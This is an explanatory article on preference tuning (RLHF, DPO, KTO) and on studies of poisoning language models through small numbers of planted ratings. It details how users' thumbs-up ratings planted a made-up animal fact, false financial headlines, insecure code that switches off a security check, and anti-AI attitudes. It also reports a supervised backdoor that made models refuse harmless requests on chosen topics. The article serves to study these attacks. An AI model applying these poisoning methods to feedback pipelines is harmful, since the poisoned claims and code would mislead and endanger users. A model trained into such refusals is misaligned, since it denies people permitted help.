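# How little preference data it takes to change what a language model says

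## How preference tuning works and how its data are counted

Preference tuning trains a language model on judgements of its answers. A person, or another model standing in for one, marks the better of two answers to the same prompt, or rates a single answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training then makes answers like the approved ones more probable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes where this stage falls in the making of ChatGPT. The company takes a model pretrained on a large body of text, fine-tunes it on examples of good answers, and then trains it against a mix of reward signals. An April 2025 update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to those signals.

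Such a judgement carries very little information, since it gives no reason and doesn't identify the sentence or claim that prompted it. The question of how few judgements can change one particular fact or habit in a model's answers therefore involves two properties of the data that are easy to confuse. Preference data are sparse when there are few judgements and coarse when each judgement carries little information. Data can have either property without the other, as with a million thumbs-up clicks, which are coarse but not sparse, or ten pages of detailed written corrections, which are only sparse.

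### From judgements to weights

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. The product of these probabilities along a whole answer is the probability of that answer. The usual notation is $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $\theta$ the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and a user sees one answer sampled from it. For example, a model asked for the capital of Australia might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.06, with the rest spread over thousands of other strings. Tuning moves probability between these answers rather than editing a list of facts, which the model doesn't have.

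Pretraining alone is not enough, because a model that faithfully imitates human text may repeat people's mistakes. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A good model should know that the misconception exists, but it should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

The oldest of the three methods in common use relies on a reward model, a second network that learns to score answers. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early example, in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip. An evaluator watched pairs of short video clips and picked the one closer to a backflip, and a network fitted a reward function to those choices. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) then taught the robot to earn that reward. Reinforcement learning from human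 feedback, or RLHF, usually means this method applied to language models.

The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one and $r$ the reward. Equal rewards predict a coin toss, and a gap of 2 predicts that the judge picks $y_w$ about 88 per cent of the time. Training sets $r$ so that the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. The policy then learns to maximise

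$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the reference model, which is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over answers drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy can move toward text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or produce only a few high-scoring answers.

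This trade-off has an exact solution, and the solution shows what $\beta$ does:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward. Take an answer that the reference model makes a thousand times less probable than its rival. To draw level it needs a reward advantage of $\beta \ln 1000$, which is about 0.69 at $\beta = 0.1$ and about 3.5 at $\beta = 0.5$. So a small $\beta$ lets modest rewards overturn strong prior leanings, and the leanings still matter, since a rarer answer always needs a larger advantage.

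Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution around, writing the reward in terms of the policy: $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The term with $Z(x)$ is very hard to compute, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards, so it cancels. What remains is a loss, a quantity for training to make small, that depends on nothing except the policy, the reference model and the pairs:

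$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The expression inside $\sigma$ is the margin, which measures how much more the policy favours the preferred answer over the rejected one than the reference model does, scaled by $\beta$. The penalty for drifting now enters implicitly, through the reference model, rather than as a separate term (*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025).

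Before the first update the policy and the reference model are identical, so the margin is zero and the loss on every pair is $\ln 2$, or 0.693. If the preferred answer then doubles in probability and the rejected one halves, at $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is only 0.14 and the loss is 0.626, which leaves a lot of room for further change. For the judgement to count as 90 per cent predictable under this loss, the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected one's must grow by a factor of $9^{1/\beta}$, which is 81 at $\beta = 0.5$ and about 3.5 billion at $\beta = 0.1$. An answer's probability is a product over its tokens, so if the preferred answer is 100 tokens long and the rejected answer's probability stays fixed, a factor of 3.5 billion means each token has to become about 25 per cent more probable on average.

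Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs still less from the judge, just a binary rating of a single answer. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took its form from prospect theory, the account by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky of how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big], \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{thumbs-up} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{thumbs-down} \end{cases}$$

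The quantity $r_\theta(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ measures how much more probable the answer has become since training began. The baseline $z_0$ is the policy's overall drift from the reference model, again a KL divergence. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$, both 1 by default, set how much a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down count ($\lambda_y$ is whichever applies). The loss is lower when an answer with a thumbs-up has gained more than the baseline, or one with a thumbs-down has gained less. Here $\beta$ controls how soon a rating stops having an effect as $r_\theta$ moves away from $z_0$. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this role similar in practice to the one $\beta$ has in DPO, and recommend a value of 0.1 for most cases.

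The baseline $z_0$ helps somewhat, but it can't be the main reason for any precision in how a thumbs-up changes the model. Computing $z_0$ exactly would be slow, so KTO estimates it by pairing prompts with answers that belong to other prompts in the same batch. If training makes an approved answer more probable regardless of the question, the estimate rises too and the gain cancels out. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this forces the model to learn what made the answer good. That seems too strong, because their procedure treats $z_0$ as a constant when it computes each update. The baseline therefore changes how heavily a rating counts but never directly penalizes making an answer more probable everywhere. When they removed it, scores on two reasoning benchmarks fell by about 4 points and were still above DPO's.

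### Number, share and bits

Researchers can state how much preference data they used in three ways, which can give quite different impressions of the same experiment: the number of judgements, their share of the training set, or the information they carry, in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two outcomes were equally likely beforehand.

A binary judgement carries at most one bit, whether it is a thumb or a choice between two answers. It carries less when the outcome is predictable. If a fraction $p$ of ratings are thumbs-up, the average information per rating is

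$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which equals 1 at $p = 0.5$ and only 0.47 at $p = 0.9$. A service whose users nearly always click thumbs-up learns less than half a bit from the average click.

In one experiment in *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025), the training set held 2,000 rated answers. Of these, 200 were planted examples, which are judgements added to produce a chosen change in the model. The other 1,800 were ordinary examples, unrelated to that change. The planted examples made up 10 per cent of the training set and carried at most 200 bits of information. Adding another 18,000 ordinary examples would cut the planted share to 1 per cent without changing the number of planted examples or the information they carried.

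The number of judgements can also grow without adding information. To compare KTO with DPO, Ethayarajh and colleagues split $n$ preference pairs into $2n$ ratings, a thumbs-up for each preferred answer and a thumbs-down for each rejected one. This doubled the count, but no human had expressed a new opinion, so the data still held no more than $n$ bits. A rating type's share of the data can also differ from its influence on training, because KTO can give thumbs-up ratings more weight when they are scarce. With one thumbs-up for every ten thumbs-down, the recommended thumbs-up weight, $\lambda_D$, is between 10 and 15, so each thumbs-up counts more than ten times as heavily as a thumbs-down.

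Feedback can be counted in bits. OpenAI estimated that the backflip took about 900 bits of human feedback and less than an hour of the evaluator's time, compared with roughly 70 hours of simulated practice. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, makes a more careful version of the argument for policy-gradient reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an answer, receives a score, and adjusts its weights to make that answer more or less likely. Each update is the product of a direction and a score. The direction depends only on the text the model wrote, so it carries no information about what the judge wants. All of that information comes from the score, and a score with two possible values can convey at most one bit.

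An experiment in the same article fits this reasoning. Training on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, provides at most about 320,000 bits of feedback. Thinking Machines trained only a small add-on of some 3 million numbers, attached to a model with 8 billion parameters, and found that the model learned as well as when they adjusted all its weights. This result is expected if the feedback contained little information to store, but it doesn't prove that the count is right.

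The ceiling of one bit per judgement covers only the labels, but planted data can also hold information in its text. Someone who plants examples normally chooses the prompts and may choose the answers too. If they write the answers they want and give all 200 a thumbs-up, the ratings are entirely predictable and hold almost no information, while the answers hold the content. Thinking Machines put the information in typical training text at around one bit per token, so 200 answers of 50 tokens each could hold something like 10,000 bits, fifty times the ceiling for the ratings (less if the answers repeat one another). The claim that 200 bits changed a model is therefore safe only if neither the prompts nor the answers contained the desired content. The proof for policy gradients assumes this, and Thinking Machines caution that the ceiling may not hold for other kinds of reinforcement learning.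 DPO and KTO differ even more from the case the proof covers, because they learn from a fixed file of examples.

Much of the evidence on preference tuning concerns only how coarse the feedback can be. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, and that with one 7-billion-parameter model it still beat DPO after they discarded 90 per cent of the thumbs-up examples. They also tried a cruder variant of reinforcement learning, which gave every preferred answer +1 and every rejected answer −1, and it did as well as DPO on every model except the largest. These results are good reasons to think that a coarse signal can be enough, but they show little about small datasets, because the training sets were large public collections of feedback. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) also used a lot of data, with 60,000 human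 labels for the summarisation task. Its labellers preferred summaries that copied whole sentences from the source, and the model learned to copy, although no one had explicitly asked for this.

Coarse judgements have drawbacks too. In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to make two chat models more accurate using roughly 2,700 preference pairs each. The pairs were short biographies, and the preferred one had a larger proportion of correct facts. Most of the tuning methods they tried, including DPO and KTO, improved the biographies, but on other topics accuracy either barely rose or fell. They suspected that a judgement on a whole paragraph doesn't show which fact was wrong. When they added about 2,000 pairs that each concerned a single fact, results improved by an average of 3.45 per cent. The gain is modest, and the extra pairs made the data larger as well as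 finer, but it suggests that how much text each judgement covers matters as well as how many judgements there are.

### Two measures of success

Hilel and colleagues use a forced-choice score to test whether tuning has planted a claim in a model. For each test question, they fix two answers, the planted one and an ordinary alternative, and compute which one the tuned model makes more probable. The score is the percentage of questions for which the planted answer is more probable. A free-generation rate instead measures how often the planted claim appears when the model writes its own answers.

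A model can score well above zero on a forced-choice test and still almost never give the planted answer in its replies. In an invented example, a tuned model is asked 100 test questions about a lake that doesn't exist. On 50 of them it gives the planted answer a probability of 0.0002 and the fixed alternative 0.0001. On the other 50 the numbers are reversed. The forced-choice score is 50 per cent, but the planted answer's average probability is 0.00015, so a user would see it about once in 6,700 replies. In nearly all the others the model would write something else, most likely that it has no record of such a lake.

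A forced-choice score also depends on the alternative that the tester picked. A clumsy or unusually long alternative loses easily, since every extra token multiplies its probability by a number below one, so the planted claim can win while still being very unlikely. The score therefore means little without the same model's score before tuning. Forced choice is good at detecting small changes. A claim that rises from one reply in a million to one in ten thousand has become a hundred times more probable, but a tester who read only a few hundred replies would almost certainly see no change. Forced choice is a reasonable way to test whether training pushed the model in the intended direction, but finding out what users will read requires letting the model answer.

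### Why the precision came as a surprise

Researchers had widely described preference tuning as changing a model's manner but not its knowledge. In Hilel and colleagues' summary of the earlier literature, tuning affected tone, style and the readiness to refuse, and these "shallow" effects were one reason why feedback from ordinary users seemed safe to train on. Rafailov and colleagues had presented the task as selecting desirable responses from the wide knowledge that a model already has. Preference tuning was also used to improve factual accuracy, and *MR-Align* (2025), which applies KTO to reasoning models for this purpose, calls that use widespread. But the usual aim was to get a model to state reliably what it had already learned, and the results of Yuan and colleagues suggested that even this was hard to extend beyond the topics in the training data. They found that tuning on biographies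 had changed less than a third as many word choices on other topics as on biographies, and concluded that the training was too superficial on the other topics.

Counting bits seemed to support the same conclusion. The argument is that if a long answer earns one bit, a few thousand answers can hardly do more than bring out behaviour already learned in pretraining. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that its writer labels speculative, replies that pretraining supplies vastly more bits, but most of them concern the prediction of incidental words, whereas every bit of reward concerns the behaviour the trainer wants. The post concedes that rewards can't teach a language from scratch and that they work when the desired change is only a few bits away from the starting model. It deals with reinforcement learning on tasks that a model can pass or fail,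 so it applies to single facts only by analogy. Still, the arithmetic supports its argument. Twenty bits are enough to pick one item out of a million equally likely ones, and 200 bits are far more than anyone needs to single out a sentence the model can already write. It was much less clear whether ratings could also establish a claim that pretraining never supplied. Hilel and colleagues tested this with thumbs-up ratings for statements about things they had made up.

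## Teaching a model a false fact with thumbs-up ratings

Hilel and colleagues made up, among other things, an animal called a Wag. Pretraining can't have taught a model anything about Wags, so if tuning makes the statement that they live in the African jungle more probable, the tuning data must be the cause. A real but obscure fact would make a weaker test, because it might have appeared in the model's pretraining text.

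The researchers published the experiments in July 2025. They used KTO to tune Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters. The ordinary examples came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers. The main experiment used 1,800 of these and 200 planted examples. Training went through the data once (one epoch) and adjusted a small add-on to the network, leaving the original weights unchanged. The model was updated after each group of 33 examples, which made about 61 updates, each using three or four planted examples on average. A run took less than an hour on one high-end graphics processor.

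Every planted statement repeated the claim that a Wag is an animal from the African jungle and added an invented detail, such as a habit or a physical feature. The researchers divided the statements between training and testing, so a high score should require more than memorizing one exact sentence. But the model could score well without inferring anything from the claim, because both sets contained it.

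### Writing the answers or only rating them

At first the researchers had full control over the planted examples. They wrote a plain question about the animal, answered it with the planted statement, and attached a thumbs-up. The forced-choice score rose from about 5 per cent to 97 per cent. So KTO can plant a claim with 200 examples, but this experiment doesn't show that coarse feedback can, because the answers contained the claim.

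A user of a chat service has much less control. Users can type any prompt and rate the response, but they can't write the response themselves, so they can reward a false statement only if the model produces it. If someone types a false claim and the model replies that the claim is false, a thumbs-up reinforces the denial.

In a second experiment, the researchers limited themselves to what such a user can do. Each planted prompt contained both the planted statement and a harmless alternative, and led the model to reply with one of the two. The simulated user then gave the planted statement a thumbs-up. A thumbs-down on the harmless reply would also push the model toward the planted statement. A script assembled the training file, and the researchers did not tamper with any live service.

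### Why the answer has to be uncertain

This method works only if the model is unsure which of the two answers to give. Suppose that it writes the planted answer with probability $p$ and the harmless one otherwise. The user then has a chance to give the planted answer a thumbs-up in a fraction $p$ of attempts. How much each thumbs-up can do depends on how far the probability still has to rise. If $s = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the log-odds of the planted answer, then

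$$\frac{d \ln p}{d s} = 1 - p$$

so at the start of training the push on $s$ from one thumbs-up is proportional to $1-p$. Multiplying by how often the chance arises gives an average push per attempt proportional to

$$p\,(1-p)$$

This is largest at $p = 0.5$, where it equals 0.25. At $p = 0.01$ and at $p = 0.99$ it is 0.0099, about 25 times smaller.

If a planted answer appears once in a hundred replies, a patient user could still collect 200 thumbs-ups in about 20,000 attempts, and each would have almost its full effect. Thumbs-ups are easy to collect when the answer appears 99 times in a hundred, but they are nearly useless because the prompt already produces the answer without any change to the weights.

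Getting a model into the middle range was easy. On a poster for the 2026 version of the work, Hilel and colleagues report that GPT-5 gave the planted answer 43 per cent of the time, Qwen 2.5 46.67 per cent and Zephyr-7B 68 per cent. By the formula above, even 68 per cent leaves the average push only 13 per cent below its maximum. The GPT-5 figure covers only this step, because the researchers could get answers to rate from OpenAI's model but could not tune it on the ratings.

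### What scores of 51 and 65 per cent mean

The forced-choice score rose from about 5 per cent to 51 per cent in one variant and 65 per cent in another, using only prompts and ratings and again with 200 planted examples among 2,000. The higher score came when the training prompts also contained the question later used in the test. Hilel and colleagues suggest that repetition linked the question to the planted answer, even though no training example consisted of the question alone. This is plausible, and it means the 65 per cent result required less generalisation than the 51 per cent one.

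A model with no preference between the two statements would score about 50 per cent. At 51 per cent, the model no longer favoured the ordinary answer on average across the test questions, although it had strongly favoured it before training. That is a large change for so little training, but the model was still some way from adopting the claim. The 97 per cent result in the full-control experiment is closer to the score expected of a model that had adopted it.

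The forced-choice test also helps the model considerably by listing the planted statement and the clean one under the question, as the poster shows. The model only has to choose the claim that a Wag is a jungle animal, not generate it. It may be unable to produce the claim unprompted, just as a person who can pick the right name from a list of two may be unable to recall it without the list.

In the user-only experiment, the training prompts and the test both offered the model two statements, and training rewarded one of them. Part of what the model learned may have been to pick the jungle animal whenever a prompt contains such a pair. This could account for some of the 51 or 65 per cent, but it can't explain all of the forced-choice results, since the model scored even higher in the full-control experiment, where the training prompts were plain questions.

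Longer answers are at a disadvantage in forced choice, but testers can correct for this by dividing the logarithm of each answer's probability by the answer's length. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), which presents a collection of university-level mathematics questions, applies this correction using the LM Evaluation Harness, the same scoring software that Hilel and colleagues used. The correction can reverse a result. For example, if a planted statement has 20 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, and the alternative has 10 tokens with a probability of 0.4 each, their log probabilities are about −13.9 and −9.2, so the alternative wins. Per token, they are about −0.69 and −0.92, so the planted statement wins. Statements with an invented detail are likely to be longer than a flat denial that the animal exists, so scoring without the correction would tend to understate the effect of the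 ratings.

Even in the user-only experiment, every planted prompt contained the full planted statement, and the rating only had to mark which of two ready-made sentences to reinforce. The experiment is therefore good evidence that sparse, coarse ratings can select a specific false claim, but no evidence that the ratings supplied the claim's content.

### False news and insecure code

False claims about an invented animal are easy to teach in one respect, because the model has no competing facts about it. The researchers therefore also planted false but plausible headlines about well-known companies and institutions, such as a sudden fall in a stock index. They varied the number of planted examples from 0 to 1,000 and ran each setting 240 times. With 250 to 1,000 planted examples, the forced-choice score was 75 to 87 per cent. Adding more ordinary examples did little to weaken the effect.

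These scores are higher than those for the animal, but they also started from a higher baseline. In the 2026 version, Hilel and colleagues report a score of 34 per cent without any planted examples, which they attribute to the tendency of small models to make things up when a financial question is ambiguous. The planted headlines raised the score by between 41 and 53 points from that baseline, compared with between 46 and 60 for the animal, so the effect was about as strong in both cases. Going from 250 planted examples to 1,000 changed the score by at most 12 points, so the first few hundred examples produced most of the effect on the forced-choice score.

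In the last test, the researchers rewarded a coding habit rather than a claim. The rewarded code switched off a routine security check on web connections, which leaves the program working but lets an attacker intercept its data. The forced-choice score for the insecure version rose from 0–3 per cent to 53 per cent.

The number of ratings this took is uncertain. Hilel and colleagues say their method generally needs only a few hundred examples, but the 2025 version of their paper lists 2,000 planted examples for the code test. The 2026 version reports the same 53 per cent but describes a training set of 2,000 examples, of which 10 per cent, or 200, were planted. One of the two descriptions is presumably a mistake. Until someone repeats the test, it is safer not to count it as evidence that 200 examples are enough.

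In all these tests, the researchers checked for broader damage to the model with TinyMMLU, a shortened version of a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models, and found no meaningful loss. In the animal experiment, the score stayed at around 60 per cent. General confusion is therefore unlikely to explain why the model chose the planted claim. But TinyMMLU is itself a forced-choice test, so it would not reveal damage to the model's writing.

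### What the models wrote when asked

The scores are much lower when the model has to answer in its own words. Hilel and colleagues report both forced-choice and free-generation rates in the 2026 version, which they presented at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. For the invented animal, the rate was 65 per cent in forced choice and 11 per cent in free generation. For the financial news, it was 86.7 and 8 per cent. The free-generation rates were this low even though they came from runs with a large volume of training data, which gave the models more opportunity to learn the claim than the runs with 200 planted examples.

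Smaller amounts of data had no visible effect on what the model wrote about the animal or the news. The researchers tried training sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples, with planted shares of 10, 30 and 40 per cent. Even with 2,000 planted examples, the most in any of these sets, the model gave the same kind of answer as before tuning. In a preliminary run with 5,000 planted examples out of 10,000, planted content appeared in 16 per cent of answers.

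For false facts, 200 ratings were enough to change which of two statements the model made more probable. Getting the model to produce the false statement on its own took thousands of ratings, and it worked about one time in six. The 65 per cent figure therefore greatly overstates the chance that a user will read the false claim. Hilel and colleagues expect that still more planted examples would close the gap. The rate did rise with volume, so they may be right, but a single preliminary run isn't enough to tell where the rise would stop.

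The comparison between the two measures is imperfect because the models behind them were trained differently. For the writing tests, the researchers cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a fifth and went through the data three times instead of once. They did this to prevent model collapse, in which a model's text degenerates. Part of the gap may therefore come from gentler training. The need for this change also suggests that a model tuned hard enough to reach 65 per cent in forced choice might not have written usable answers at all, and the TinyMMLU check would not have detected this.

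The scoring method probably inflates the free-generation rates too. The researchers had another language model, GPT-4o, judge whether each answer contained planted content, and told it to count any claim that treats an invented entity as real. Small models often make up descriptions of things that they have no information about, so some of the 11 per cent could be ordinary invention unrelated to the ratings. The same model's free-generation rate before tuning, scored by the same judge, would show how much to subtract.

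Insecure code is the exception. With 2,000 training examples, 10 per cent of them planted, the tuned model wrote the insecure version in 60 per cent of its solutions, slightly above the forced-choice score of 53. The difference from the animal makes sense, because a programming request already leads the model to write nearly all of the required code and the planted habit changes only one setting, whereas a question about a Wag requires the model to abandon its usual kind of answer from the first few words. Hilel and colleagues draw a similar contrast between shifting a model toward something it already does and making it assert something new, which matters for whether any of this counts as new knowledge. The code result is the strongest evidence in either version of how little data it takes, provided that the count of 200 planted examples is correct.

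### The same gap under DPO

All of these results used KTO, so some peculiarity of that method might have explained them. Hilel and colleagues state in their workshop abstract that the effects persist under both KTO and DPO, but their numbers show only that DPO can move the model in the planted direction. With 2,000 examples, 10 per cent of them planted preference pairs, the forced-choice figure under DPO was 11 per cent and the free-generation rate was 5 per cent. The wording leaves it unclear whether 11 per cent is the score itself or the increase over the untuned model. On either reading the effect is much smaller than the 51 or 65 per cent under KTO, although Hilel and colleagues describe the two as comparable. They kept the DPO settings as close as possible to the KTO ones, and settings chosen for DPO might have produced a larger effect.

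Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), a separate group, provide much stronger evidence about DPO in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*. They mainly studied what happens when someone secretly plants examples in benchmark data, the question sets on which developers test and sometimes train their models. Most of their experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate given answers. In an appendix, they used DPO to train two models, Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B, that others had already fine-tuned on helpful answers. They trained each for one epoch on a public set of human preference pairs in which 10 per cent of the pairs were planted. In each planted pair, the prompt concerned AI, the preferred answer expressed a negative attitude to AI that nobody had asked for, and the rejected answer gave similar information without the attitude.

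Wu and colleagues then measured two things. For each planted training pair they computed

$$m(x) = \log p(y_w \mid x) - \log p(y_l \mid x)$$

which is positive when the tuned model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Unlike the margin, it makes no comparison with the reference model, so it shows the ranking as it stands. Before tuning, Pythia ranked 6.5 per cent of the planted pairs as intended and Qwen 1.3 per cent. Afterwards the figures were 98.7 and 99.6 per cent. The other measure was how often the models expressed the negative attitude when they answered new prompts about AI. This rose from 1 per cent to 30 per cent for Pythia, and from 1 to only 7 per cent for Qwen.

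The table shows these results alongside those of Hilel and colleagues, which are in the first four rows. The ranking column gives forced-choice scores for those rows, but for the last two it gives the share of training pairs ranked correctly.

| Planted content | Tuning | Ranked first, before → after (%) | Written when asked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | KTO | 5 → 65 | 11, with more data |
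| Financial news | KTO | 34 → 86.7 | 8, with more data |
| Insecure code | KTO | 0–3 → 53 | 60 |
| Invented animal | DPO | 5 → 11 (or a rise of 11 points) | 5 |
| Negative attitude to AI, Pythia-2.8B | DPO | 6.5 → 98.7 | 30 |
| Negative attitude to AI, Qwen2.5-7B | DPO | 1.3 → 99.6 | 7 |

Qwen is the most striking case because it learned the planted ranking almost perfectly but showed the planted behaviour in only one answer out of fourteen. Wu and colleagues suggest that this may be due to the form of the DPO loss, which depends on how the two answers in a pair compare and doesn't directly reward making the preferred one probable.

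*Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives a small theoretical example of how this can happen. A prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. People slightly prefer A to B and strongly prefer both to C. A model can correctly rank A above B and still put most of its probability on C. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.4 each and C 0.2, and that tuning changes these to 0.02 for A, 0.001 for B and 0.979 for C. The model has improved on the pair of A and B, since A is now 20 times as probable as B, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the loss on that pair has fallen from 0.693 to 0.55. But A is also 20 times less probable than it was, and about 98 users out of 100 will read C. The loss on that pair doesn't measure how much probability has moved to C.

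In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the rejected answer in a planted pair was one fixed text. A model can answer a question about AI without criticising it in many other ways, and making that one text less likely doesn't make the others less likely. This would explain why the model ranked the answers almost perfectly while its writing changed only modestly.

But the form of the loss can't fully explain the gap for facts, which was just as wide with KTO. KTO doesn't use pairs, and a thumbs-up raises the probability of the rated answer itself. A simpler explanation may apply to both methods. As in the example of the invented lake, the planted answer may have become more likely than one fixed alternative while both remained rare.

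Wu and colleagues also changed two things at once in their comparison. They measured ranking on pairs the model had trained on, but writing on prompts it had never seen. Some of the drop from 99.6 to 7 per cent may therefore reflect ordinary failure to generalise. Testing the ranking on new pairs would separate the two causes, because a failure to generalise would lower that score too. The result shows that near-perfect ranking in training doesn't guarantee the behaviour in use, but the reason remains unclear.

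Their supervised experiments show that a little data can plant a habit in a model's own writing when the training rewards it directly. In one, 266 of the 13,300 training examples (2 per cent) paired harmless requests about certain sensitive topics with refusals. After training, Qwen2.5-3B refused 91.67 per cent of new harmless requests on those topics, and Gemma 3 4B refused 99.67 per cent. A few hundred examples to imitate appear to change a model's writing far more than preference pairs do, though the comparison with the DPO experiment is loose because the behaviour and the models differ.

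### An unexpectedly complete change in ranking

DPO reversed the rankings more thoroughly than earlier research would suggest. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) found that tuned models rank answers far less accurately than they could under ideal conditions, and that DPO rarely corrects a pair that the reference model ranks wrongly. It also proves that even mild ranking errors in the reference model can make correction virtually impossible.

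This happens because the margin compares the trained model with the reference model. Suppose the reference model makes the rejected answer 20,000 times as probable as the preferred one, and training improves the ratio by a factor of 1,000. At $\beta = 0.1$, the loss on the pair falls from 0.693 to about 0.41, which is good progress by that measure. But the rejected answer is still 20 times as probable as the preferred one, so a forced-choice test would show no change.

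In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the reference models ranked more than 93 per cent of the planted pairs the wrong way round, and tuning reversed nearly all of them. This may be compatible with models' general resistance to preference data. Ordinary preference pairs differ in many ways, such as accuracy, length and tone, and a change that helps with one pair may hurt another. The planted pairs all differed in the same way, so they all pushed the weights in a similar direction. The answers within a pair also conveyed similar information, which probably kept the initial ratios small enough to overturn. Neither explanation has direct experimental support, but both suggest that a model's general resistance to preference data is a poor predictor of its resistance to a small, uniform set of planted examples.

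This also makes the forced-choice results of Hilel and colleagues look stronger. A forced-choice score rises only when the planted statement becomes more probable than the ordinary one, so smaller gains don't count. Moving the score from 5 to 51 per cent with 61 updates means that the planted statement overtook the ordinary one on nearly half of the test questions. The ratings had a strong effect on the model's probabilities, but not strong enough to put the false claim into many of its answers.

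### How far the results reach

Hilel and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a few examples: two invented animals, four financial headlines and, in the code test, one programming habit. With 240 runs per setting in the news experiment, a lucky training run is unlikely to have produced the result, but repeated runs on the same four headlines don't show whether a fifth would behave the same way. The gap between 60 per cent for written insecure code and 8 per cent for written false news suggests that results depend heavily on the kind of content, so an average over a few examples shouldn't be taken as a general success rate.

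The 2025 version also relied on one small model and one loss. The workshop version tested its prompts on GPT-5 and Qwen 2.5, but all the tuning still used Zephyr-7B. Larger models may be harder to shift from "I don't know of such an animal", or they may learn a planted claim from fewer examples, as they do most things. The experiments can't show which. Of the two models that Wu and colleagues tuned with DPO, the larger wrote the planted behaviour less often, but the models came from different families and each result rests on a single run. Wu and colleagues also give the planted data in the DPO experiment only as a share, 10 per cent, so their result is good evidence about the difference between ranking and writing but almost no evidence about how few judgements it takes.

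Another unknown, as Hilel and colleagues point out, is how companies filter the feedback on their commercial services, since outsiders may not be able to examine this. The experiments assume that the planted ratings reach the training set intact.

Finally, Hilel and colleagues describe the changes as persistent and durable. The planted claim did outlast the prompt that introduced it, because the change was in the model's weights and would affect every later user. But the researchers tested each model right after a single round of tuning. A service that keeps collecting feedback also keeps retraining its model, and these experiments don't measure whether a claim planted in one round would survive the next.

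## Number of examples or share of the dataset

Suppose a chat service trains on a million ratings. If the effect depends on the number of planted examples, the 200 used in the invented-animal experiment could be enough to change its model. If it depends on their share of the dataset, which was 10 per cent in that experiment, it would take 100,000. Many experiments don't show which matters, because the researchers planted more and more examples in a dataset of fixed size, so the number and the share rose together.

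### Where the early figures came from

Before 2025, researchers mostly reported shares. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a language model mention a chosen company or group in a chosen tone. They had another model write the planted answers and added the resulting pairs to two public datasets. They added 3,500 pairs, or 1 per cent, to Stanford Human Preferences, which has 349,000 pairs drawn from votes on Reddit. They also added 2,000 pairs, or 4.6 per cent, to a 44,000-pair part of HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic.

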